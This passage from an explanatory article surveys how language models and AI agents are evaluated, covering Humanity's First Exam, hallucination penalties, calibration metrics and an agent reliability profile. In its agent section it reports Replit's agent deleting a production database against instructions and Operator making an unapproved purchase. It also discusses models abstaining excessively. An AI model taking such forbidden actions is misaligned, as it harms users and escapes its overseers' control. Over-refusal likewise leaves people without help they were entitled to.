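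Kodavali and Singh also altered the answer choices. Replacing a wrong option with "None of these" slightly raised most models' accuracy on every benchmark except MuSR. This is expected, because the change removes an option that might have tempted the model. Replacing a wrong option with "All of the above" lowered accuracy on MMLU and MuSR and made little difference on MMLU-Pro.

Accuracy fell most when "None of these" replaced the correct option. Kodavali and Singh treat this as a test of robustness, but it changes the task. A model can answer the original question by picking the option that looks best, whereas the new version requires it to reject every specific answer, which takes more knowledge. The correct choice is also worded differently. A lower score might mean that the model is easily confused, or that it never knew the answer well enough to rule out the others. On MuSR, accuracy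 rose after the change. The models tended to choose "None of these" when a question had only two or three options, so a bias towards the phrase raised their scores.

The changes to open-ended tasks raise a similar problem. Kodavali and Singh changed some of the requirements in IFEval, which has instructions that a program can check. One prompt originally asked for exactly two names for God, and the changed version asked for four. Performance fell by 2.85% on average, but some of that drop may reflect harder requirements, since four names are harder to supply than two.

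LANTERN's check on meaning is also weaker than the one Faghih and colleagues used. It compared word frequencies in the original and altered MMLU-Pro questions and found no significant difference. But two sets of questions can have almost the same word frequencies even if some of the questions have become unreadable. The evidence from LANTERN is therefore strongest for typing errors on MMLU, where most of the text survives and the right answer stays the same.

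### Easy questions asked sixteen times

Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test of much newer models, on 24 November 2026. It repeats and varies questions that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do, while someone who wants to automate a task needs to know how often the model will fail at something simple.

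Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The right answer can differ within a family, so the families are more like the templates of *GSM-Symbolic* than sets of paraphrases.

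The main score is family pass^4. Faisal reports that the researchers sampled each prompt six times, and that a model passes a family only if four attempts at each of the four prompts all succeed. One family score therefore covers 16 answers, which fits Kelly and colleagues' description of the score as covering both repeated runs and related variants. The requirement is severe. If the researchers use the standard pass^k estimator for each prompt, a model that answers a prompt correctly five times out of six scores C(5,4)/C(6,4), or one third, on that prompt. One wrong answer among the family's 24 would then cut the family's score from 1 to one third.

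Kelly and colleagues evaluated 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on the first attempt, and all five scored 100% on family pass@4, the lenient score, which counts a family as solved if the model solves it at least once. On family pass^4, the strict score, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

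OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% at the first attempt and 92.4% on the strict score. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row only about 70% of the time. Astra's errors must therefore cluster in a few families, so it is more like the hypothetical Model A than Model B.

The strict score also widens the spread among the top five models, from about two points in accuracy to about 12 points. Part of this increase occurs because requiring 16 right answers magnifies small differences in the error rate. The strict score is also less precise than the number of prompts suggests. With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of error of up to about 4.5 points either way from chance in the selection of families. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that the researchers computed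 their confidence intervals by resampling whole families, which is the right approach when the prompts in a family are so alike.

Small error rates matter most when a task has many steps. Rojas notes that a model with 96–98% accuracy on single questions can fail most multi-step tasks. If errors are independent and accuracy is 97% at each step, the model is more likely to fail than succeed once a task has 23 steps. Humanity's First Exam doesn't test this directly. Kelly and colleagues used only single questions so that the results would not depend on an agent's tools and environment, which an evaluator can also vary.

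Most of the remaining failures involved pictures, with errors in visual perception accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with errors in text and symbols. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, so the overall score depends heavily on vision. A company that wants a model to answer written questions would learn more from the 57 families that contain only text.

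### How Google DeepMind chose the questions

The prompts are not a representative sample of easy questions, because they were selected for model failures. Kelly and colleagues began with failures widely shared on social media and used them to decide which abilities to test. They then wrote new seed prompts and tried each one four times on five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two versions of Google's own Gemini 3.1. They kept only prompts that at least one model got wrong at least once and that had "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd for such a capable model.

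This rule removed every question that all five models answered correctly in all 20 attempts. Most simple requests to a modern model may well be of that kind. The 85.8% average therefore covers only easy-looking questions that some model had already answered wrongly, so it is not evidence that the best models fail one simple task in seven. Estimating the failure rate on simple questions in general would require a sample that includes the ones models always get right.

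The rule admitted some questions that models rarely miss. A prompt that each of the five models answers correctly 99% of the time still has an 18% chance of producing at least one error in 20 attempts. The benchmark therefore mixes consistent failures with occasional errors, and repeated sampling helps tell them apart.

Selection also affects comparisons between models. In the post that announced the benchmark, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google says that frontier models made significant progress on it over the previous six months. The researchers had chosen the seeds in May and June because models of that time failed them. Those models would probably look worse on these prompts than on a neutral set of easy questions, which exaggerates the improvement since. The rule may also slightly favour OpenAI if models from the same company share weaknesses, because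 only one of the five models used for the selection came from OpenAI.

Human performance gives another reason for caution, because perfect consistency over 16 answers is clearly a harder standard than "easy for humans" implies. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed prompt in the final set correctly, but that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best five models did better on their first attempt, although the human figure covers only the seeds and the models' figure covers all the prompts. A person with an independent 90.8% chance on each answer would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time. People's mistakes probably cluster too, which would make the true figure higher. Perfect consistency may still be the right standard for automated work, since a company can expect more of software than of an employee.

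Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. It is also offering $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Rojas expects the winning entries to shape later versions of the exam. Each version would then target the weaknesses of the models available at the time, so a model's score could fall from one version to the next without the model getting worse.

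## The argument for weighing errors by their cost

Repeating and rephrasing questions shows how often a model fails, but still counts every failure equally. When Faghih and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase questions before answering them, its accuracy rose slightly, but it also gave many more wrong answers because it mostly stopped declining to answer. Anyone who relied on its answers would have been much worse off.

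Accuracy does not distinguish a wrong answer from an abstention, such as "I don't know", because both score zero. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each got 38.80% of their responses right. Gemma was wrong in 58.67% of cases and Llama in 30.00%, because Llama abstained far more often.

Accuracy also does not measure how serious a mistake is. Researchers have proposed penalizing wrong answers more than abstentions and weighting mistakes by severity.

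### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks contribute to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence. If a model is asked for the birthday of a person it knows nothing about, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score however unsure the model is, as it does for a student in an exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers.

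The researchers, most of them from OpenAI, trace the falsehoods themselves to an earlier stage, when a model first learns to predict the text in a huge collection of writing. They show mathematically that this produces some errors even if the collection contains none. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn, so if 20% of the birthdays in the collection appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training reduces such errors. But a technique that replaces guesses with "I don't know" also removes the correct guesses, which lowers accuracy, so developers who choose by accuracy will reject it.

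Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K to the list. It also notes that some developers use GSM8K for training rewards, so the scoring rule can directly shape a model's behaviour.

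This argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how much hallucination it causes. *KARL* (2026) provides some evidence on that by comparing ways of training models to abstain. Models rewarded only for right answers became accurate, but they stopped abstaining altogether and hallucinated excessively.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the problem will not disappear as accuracy improves, because some real questions will always be impossible to answer, such as a request for an unlisted birthday. A model trained to guess will guess at those too.

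### A penalty that depends on a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule with a threshold t, a number from 0 up to but not including 1:

- a right answer earns 1 point
- an abstention earns 0
- a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t).

If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer when its chance of being right exceeds t and abstain otherwise.

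With a threshold of t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points, so a model needs nine right answers to make up for one wrong one. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain. At 95%, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so the model should answer. At exactly 90%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 3 points at t = 0.75. At t = 0 there is no penalty, and the score is ordinary accuracy.

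An evaluator can get the same effect without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and a fraction t for "I don't know". If t is 0.75, answering raises a model's expected score only when its answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

Exams such as the American SAT have used penalties like this in the past. Kalai and colleagues also suggest stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A hidden penalty favors cautious models if it is high and bold ones if it is low, so the result depends partly on which model happens to suit the test. If the penalty is stated, a single model can be the best at every threshold. They would also add open rubrics to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh many accuracy scores.

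### Testing the rule on four models

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this on all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They ran each model normally and with a check in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention a penalty.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with penalty of 1 | Score with penalty of 1 and check |
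|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered accuracy but raised the penalised score for all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped the check.

The ranking also changed: without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 was last by accuracy but second when wrong answers lost a point, because it declined about a third of the questions. This advantage came mainly from its greater caution by default, and it disappeared when the questions stated the penalty. All four models then scored higher, but Grok 4 rose to 0.22 and GPT-5 to 0.18, while Claude reached only 0.14. Kalai and colleagues do not present this as a controlled comparison between companies, because they used default settings and did not match the models'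 costs.

The models did not adjust enough to higher stakes. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues also report that, with an open rubric, the check improved scores even when wrong answers carried no penalty. In that case, though, when the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining. The accuracy gain of one to two points therefore shows the value of a second attempt rather than of abstaining.

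### Measuring how well a model knows when it is right

A model can follow the scoring rule only if it can judge its own chance of being right. Evaluators test this by asking for a confidence figure with each answer and comparing the figures with which answers were correct. Three measures are common for this comparison.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on calibration. The evaluator sorts N answers into groups with similar confidence. For each group b, which has n_b answers, the evaluator finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then averages the gaps:

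ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |share right in b − average confidence in b|

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence p_i and the result y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means the confidence separates them no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Lower is better for the other two measures.

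Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get five right:

| | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 50% on every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Model D | 80% on five answers, of which four are right, and 20% on the other five, of which one is right | 0 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Model E | 95% on the five right answers and 85% on the five wrong ones | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1 |

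Model C is perfectly calibrated, since it gives every answer 50% confidence and half of its answers are right. But because its confidence never varies, it doesn't help identify the five wrong answers. Model D is equally well calibrated and much more useful, because most of its mistakes are among its low-confidence answers. Model E is badly overconfident, but its confidence is higher for every right answer than for any wrong one.

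Under the scoring rule with t = 0.75 and a penalty of 3, Model C should decline every question and scores 0. Model D answers the five questions on which it is 80% confident and scores 4 − 3 = 1. Model E answers all ten based on its own confidence figures and scores 5 − 15 = −10. A user who had noticed how Model E's confidence relates to its accuracy could raise its score to 5 by accepting only answers with a confidence above 90%, but no such adjustment can improve Model C's score.

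McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) note in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that the Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to separate cases. A single figure can therefore hide which problem a model has, as with Model E, which has the worst Brier score of the three despite its perfect AUROC. They consider calibration most important when a clinician sees the probability or when that probability determines what happens to a patient next.

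### Rankings when wrong answers cost points

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built the benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* around a penalty for wrong answers. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and require short, exact answers. The models have no search tools, and they are told to answer only if they are confident because abstaining is better than being wrong.

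Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining responses. The main score, which runs from −100 to 100, is:

index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

A wrong answer therefore loses as many points as a right answer gains, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, i/(p + i + a), which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct.

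At the launch in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% but the highest index, 4.8. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly and had an index of about −10. Only three of the 36 models had an index above zero.

The models of 2026 do far better, but the most accurate model still isn't the one with the highest index. In early September, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 67%, while GPT-6 Astra led the index with 44 to Fable's 43. A one-point difference on one set of questions means little.

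The gap is larger in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 again had the highest accuracy, 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable with 46. Carbon's index and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only about 5% incorrectly, while Fable answered about 22% incorrectly.

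The penalty changes which model comes first, but it does not overturn the whole ranking. Fable and Opus 5.5 are among the leaders on both measures. A buyer choosing between Fable and Carbon would learn much more from how many wrong answers each gives than from their accuracy.

The hallucination rate is misleading when read alone, because a model can achieve a very low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer only a few. In the September results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, but was not among the leaders by accuracy or index. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in October, 4%, but was not among the top three by index, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

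### Weighing mistakes by severity

A penalty of 1 or 9 points still applies equally to every wrong answer. Evaluators in some fields have long weighted some kinds of error more heavily than others. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition that appears in 5% of patients' notes. A model that always answers "negative" would be 95% accurate but miss every case.

When a model has to list a patient's diagnoses, they suggest the Tversky index, which weighs missed items and false additions separately:

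index = correct items / (correct items + α × false additions + β × missed items)

A patient has four diagnoses. One model lists only two of them, and another lists all four plus four wrong ones. With α = β = 1, both score 0.5. If the evaluator considers a missed diagnosis worse than a wrong one, and so halves the weight on wrong diagnoses (α = 0.5) and doubles the weight on missed ones (β = 2), the first model scores 2/6, or 0.33, and the second 4/6, or 0.67.

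Translation has a more detailed system, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A trained annotator marks each error, assigns it to a category such as accuracy, terminology or style, and rates its severity. Penalty points depend on severity, and a common scheme gives 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The evaluator adds up the points and usually divides the total by the length of the text.

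Two translations of a medicine leaflet might be equally long, one with four clumsy phrases, each a minor error, and the other with a single mistake that changes a dose from 10 mg to 100 mg. The second translation scores better on a count of errors but worse when they are weighted by severity, with 25 penalty points against 4 for the first. The annotator's record also shows what went wrong, which a single overall rating would not.

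MQM depends on people who can find and grade every error, so it is slow and expensive. For OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians made some of these judgements in advance. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 conversations about health, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion a value from −10 to 10 points, positive for things a good reply should do and negative for things it should not do. A language model then judges which criteria a reply meets. The reply's score is the sum of those criteria's points divided by the highest possible total.

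Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the criteria give 10 points for advice to call an ambulance, 5 for a clear explanation, and −8 for a suggestion to wait until morning. A clear reply that advises calling an ambulance scores 15/15. A clear reply that omits this advice scores 5/15, and one that also recommends waiting scores (5 − 8)/15, or −0.2. If the criteria listed only desirable features, the harmful reply would score the same as the incomplete one. Negative criteria catch only mistakes that the physicians anticipated and the grading model detects.

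HealthBench also has a worst-of-k score. The evaluator scores k replies to each conversation, keeps the lowest score, and averages those lowest scores across conversations. If three replies to the same conversation score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, their mean is 0.6 but the worst of three is 0.2. When every score is either 0 or 1, worst-of-k is the same as pass^k. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that average scores on HealthBench doubled within a year, but that worst-case performance was about a third lower than the average. Those figures come from 2025 and are weak evidence of the gap in current models.

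Some evaluators go further and give no credit to an output that contains one serious error. In Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, where models produce legal documents, a document that meets every criterion still scores zero if it contains a material hallucination. This rule suits a law firm that could not file such a document, but it would be a poor way to score a rough first draft that a lawyer intends to check line by line.

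### Who chooses the weights?

The weights given to errors can decide which model ranks first, so critics can reasonably object that whoever sets them has too much influence. For example, if Claude Fable 5.1's and Gemini 4 Carbon's answers stayed as they were in October, Fable would lead with no penalty for errors, but Carbon would lead with any penalty above roughly half a point. With a penalty of 9, Fable would score far below zero, while Carbon would stay above zero.

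Kalai and colleagues accept that any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Ideally, the penalty would match the real harm of a mistake, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They propose stating the threshold openly and testing models at several thresholds, so that readers can look up the result for the one closest to their needs. Medical researchers do something similar in decision curve analysis, which McKinney and colleagues recommend when a model's output leads directly to treatment. It shows the net benefit of using a model over a range of thresholds and compares it with treating everyone or no one.

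Evaluators who don't choose weights still use them implicitly. Accuracy gives wrong answers a weight of zero, which few users would choose deliberately.

Transferring weights from one use to another is harder. A made-up expansion of an acronym usually does little damage, while a made-up load limit for a lift could kill someone. Even for the lift, a figure that is too high is far worse than one that is too low. A single threshold can't account for these differences, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not distinguish errors of different magnitude. MQM and HealthBench can account for them, but their weights reflect the judgements of particular experts about particular kinds of text. A company that uses a model for contracts could borrow the method but would have to choose its own weights.

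Stating the penalty also makes a test less like ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. A model that follows a stated confidence threshold of 0.9 might still guess carelessly when a parent asks about a dose of medicine. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with hidden, realistic penalties could measure whether a model adjusts to the stakes without being told them, though they expect the harms to be difficult to assess.

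### Do penalties make models abstain too often?

A model can avoid every mistake by never answering. On KGHaluBench, GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93% of the questions, GPT-5-Mini 49.67% and Claude Sonnet 4 49.40%. The benchmark's creators consider these refusal rates a serious limit on how useful the models are.

The scoring rule discourages unnecessary abstention. With t = 0.9, a model that declines a question it has a 95% chance of answering correctly gives up half a point on average. A model that always abstains scores exactly zero. Jackson and colleagues admit that zero would have placed fourth out of 36 on their benchmark in 2025, because most of the models were wrong often enough to score below zero. The leaders now score around 50, so a model that always abstained would be far behind them.

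The danger is greater in training. *KARL* describes an "abstention trap", in which a model learns early in training that "I don't know" is safe and stops trying to answer. In one setting, the model quickly reached 100% abstention. Several earlier training methods increased abstention but made models noticeably less accurate. *KARL*'s proposed method improved accuracy about as much as training that rewarded only right answers, and its models abstained much more often.

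*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that the size of the reward for abstaining matters. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Over-abstention therefore looks like a problem developers can reduce by adjusting the reward, rather than an unavoidable result of penalising mistakes.

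But abstaining can also do harm, and a rule that always scores it as zero ignores this. Someone who asks about chest pain and gets only "I don't know" may lose time that matters. HealthBench partly covers such cases, because a reply with nothing useful in it earns no points for urgent advice. KGHaluBench recommends that a model that can't answer should at least tell the user where to find reliable information.

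## A reliability profile for AI agents

AI agents can do damage through their actions as well as through what they write. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted an entire production database despite instructions forbidding such changes. A few months earlier, a journalist had asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs, and it spent $31.43 on a delivery service without his approval. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite both cases in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* to argue for broader evaluation. Their reliability profile combines repeated runs, rephrased instructions, confidence figures and severity weights.

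The researchers took their four dimensions from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where engineers assess the frequency of failures separately from their severity. The US aviation regulator, for example, has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Rabanser and colleagues assess an AI agent's reliability by measuring twelve aspects of its behaviour, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't calculate this probability for agents because researchers have not agreed on what counts as a failure, and nobody can list in advance all the requests and websites an agent will meet.

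| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when conditions change | Tool faults, changed formats, paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
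| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this could do | Compliance, harm severity |

### Consistency of results, actions and costs

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task. If p_t is the share of runs of task t that succeed, and there are T tasks:

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p is 0.5. Subtracting the ratio of the variance to this maximum from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the results agree, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

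The hypothetical Model A, which always solves the same eight tasks out of ten, scores 1. Model B, which solves every task with probability 0.8, has a true score of 0.36. Scores from five runs tend to make agents look more consistent than they are, because a few runs often agree by chance. Model B would average about 0.49 over five runs, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

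Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website for the researchers' results, explains that the February version's formula for outcome consistency mistakenly gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, whether the agent had succeeded in four runs out of five or in two. Four readers independently noticed the mistake. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's post about the February version, *New Paper*, gives outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%, which are now out of date.

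Two more metrics compare the actions the agent took to reach its result in different runs. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two runs have the same mix of actions and 1 when they have no action types in common. The second compares the order of the actions, using the Levenshtein distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other) divided by the length of the longer sequence. For both metrics, the evaluator averages the values over all pairs of runs and subtracts that average from 1.

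Suppose a coding agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, and searches, edits, reads and tests in the next. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the first metric is 1. Two substitutions turn one sequence into the other, so the distance is 2/4 and the second metric is 0.5. Order can matter even when both runs succeed. If a sales agent sometimes charges a credit card before checking the stock, an interruption between the two steps leaves the customer charged for an item that may be unavailable.

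The last consistency metric measures how much an agent's use of resources such as money, time and tool calls varies across runs. The evaluator divides each resource's standard deviation by its mean, averages these ratios, and converts the average x into a score of e^(−x). If the standard deviation is half the mean for every resource, the agent scores e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

Users may not want all of this consistency. An agent that produces the same ideas every time works poorly for brainstorming, and one that always follows the same steps may adapt badly to an obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out or reweighting any metric that conflicts with the agent's purpose.

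### Robustness and predictability

All three robustness metrics use the same ratio:

robustness = min(accuracy under changed conditions / original accuracy, 1)

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% under changed conditions scores 0.9. The score can't exceed 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better under the changed conditions than under the original ones.

The ratio compares two averages, so losses on some tasks can cancel gains on others, as they did when Faghih and colleagues reworded questions for Qwen-3 1.7B. An agent with 50% accuracy could score a perfect 1 for paraphrases even if every result had changed. The metric would detect these changes only if it compared results task by task.

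To measure predictability, the evaluator asks the agent to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. The evaluator then computes the expected calibration error, AUROC and Brier score as for question answering, and subtracts the calibration error and Brier score from 1 so that higher is better for all three. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-reported confidence because it is the only kind available to most users of commercial models. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research papers, objects that self-reported confidence is often poorly calibrated and changes with the wording of the request.

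The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. In the published results, the predictability score always equals the Brier metric, so calibration and discrimination affect the overall score only through that metric.

### Severity weights for an agent's actions

An LLM judge measures safety by comparing the full record of each run with a list of rules. On τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the judge looks for changes the customer didn't authorise, wrong charges or refunds, skipped identity checks, exposure of other people's data, and exceptions to policy that a customer obtained through pressure. It also rates the severity of each error from 0 to 10. The researchers convert these ratings into weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. If an agent makes several errors in one task, only the worst counts.

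Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. The harm score is 1 minus the average weight in the tasks that do have one. Together they give the safety score:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of its tasks, and half of the violations have a weight of 0.25 and the other half a weight of 1.0. Compliance is 0.9. The average weight is 0.625, so the harm score is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. Safety is 1 − 0.1 × 0.625 = 0.9375.

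Very different agents can get the same score. An agent that commits a minor violation in a quarter of its tasks also scores 0.9375, and so does one that does something disastrous in one of every sixteen tasks. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging hides rare but severe failures. They say they are still working on how to measure safety.

GPT-5.5's results on τ-bench show what would happen if the average included safety. According to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, its compliance was 0.936 and its harm score 0.400, which gives a safety score of 0.962. Its average over the other three dimensions was 0.89. Including safety would have raised that average to 0.90, even though the agent broke a rule in about 6% of cases and its violations had an average weight of 0.6.

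The weights are debatable. The most severe violation counts only four times as much as a minor one, so deleting a company's database once lowers the score as much as four minor violations in separate tasks. The conversion from ratings to weights is also lenient. The judge's instructions describe ratings of 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposed personal data and security problems as examples, but the researchers treat these ratings as medium and give them a weight of 0.5.

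### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks that make different demands on an agent.

GAIA contains questions that require an agent to browse the web, open files or run code. People usually get more than 90% of them right. The researchers used 165 tasks at three levels of difficulty and compared each answer with a stored one. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. An airline agent works with a fixed set of tools and a simulated customer, so it can approach a task in far fewer ways than an agent on the open web.

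Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, but results still varied for reasons such as rounding and the load on the provider's servers. Reasoning models kept their default settings, so differences in consistency between them and other models partly reflect the settings.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and incomplete sentences. In another set of runs, a program made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2, mostly through timeouts, server errors and rate-limit errors. A third change affected formats but not content. For instance, a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber".

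The table shows results averaged over both benchmarks for the least accurate agent, the most accurate one, and all 15.

| Metric | Least accurate agent (16.7%) | Most accurate agent (80.0%) | Range for all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55–0.87 |
| Mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.77–0.90 |
| Order of actions | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58–0.78 |
| Use of resources | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.68–0.81 |
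| Tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Changed formats | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Paraphrases | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54–0.75 |
| Brier metric | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.43–0.84 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Harm score | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.39–0.88 |

### Small gains overall

The main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of new models, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 79.5% and a consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench, compared with 62.8% and 0.61 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the narrower choice of actions in τ-bench makes consistent behaviour easier.

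Comparing the trends in accuracy and reliability directly exaggerates the gap between them, because the least accurate agent already has an overall reliability of 0.69, which leaves much less room for improvement than its accuracy of 16.7%. It makes more sense to compare how far each measure falls short of a perfect score. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the share of failed tasks falls from 83% to 20%, or by about three quarters, while the shortfall in reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.15, or by about half. Reliability still improves less than accuracy, but "small improvements" understates the difference in reliability between these two agents.

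The researchers say they designed the metrics so that greater accuracy would not automatically mean greater reliability. The Brier metric doesn't fully meet this aim, because an agent that is always 100% confident has a Brier metric equal to its accuracy and would gain by solving more tasks. This matters because predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the lowest- and highest-ranked agents. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92.

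Rabanser and colleagues also concede that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. A straight line through their February results would have reached perfect reliability in three years. They doubt this will happen, because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%.

### Where agents improved and where they did not

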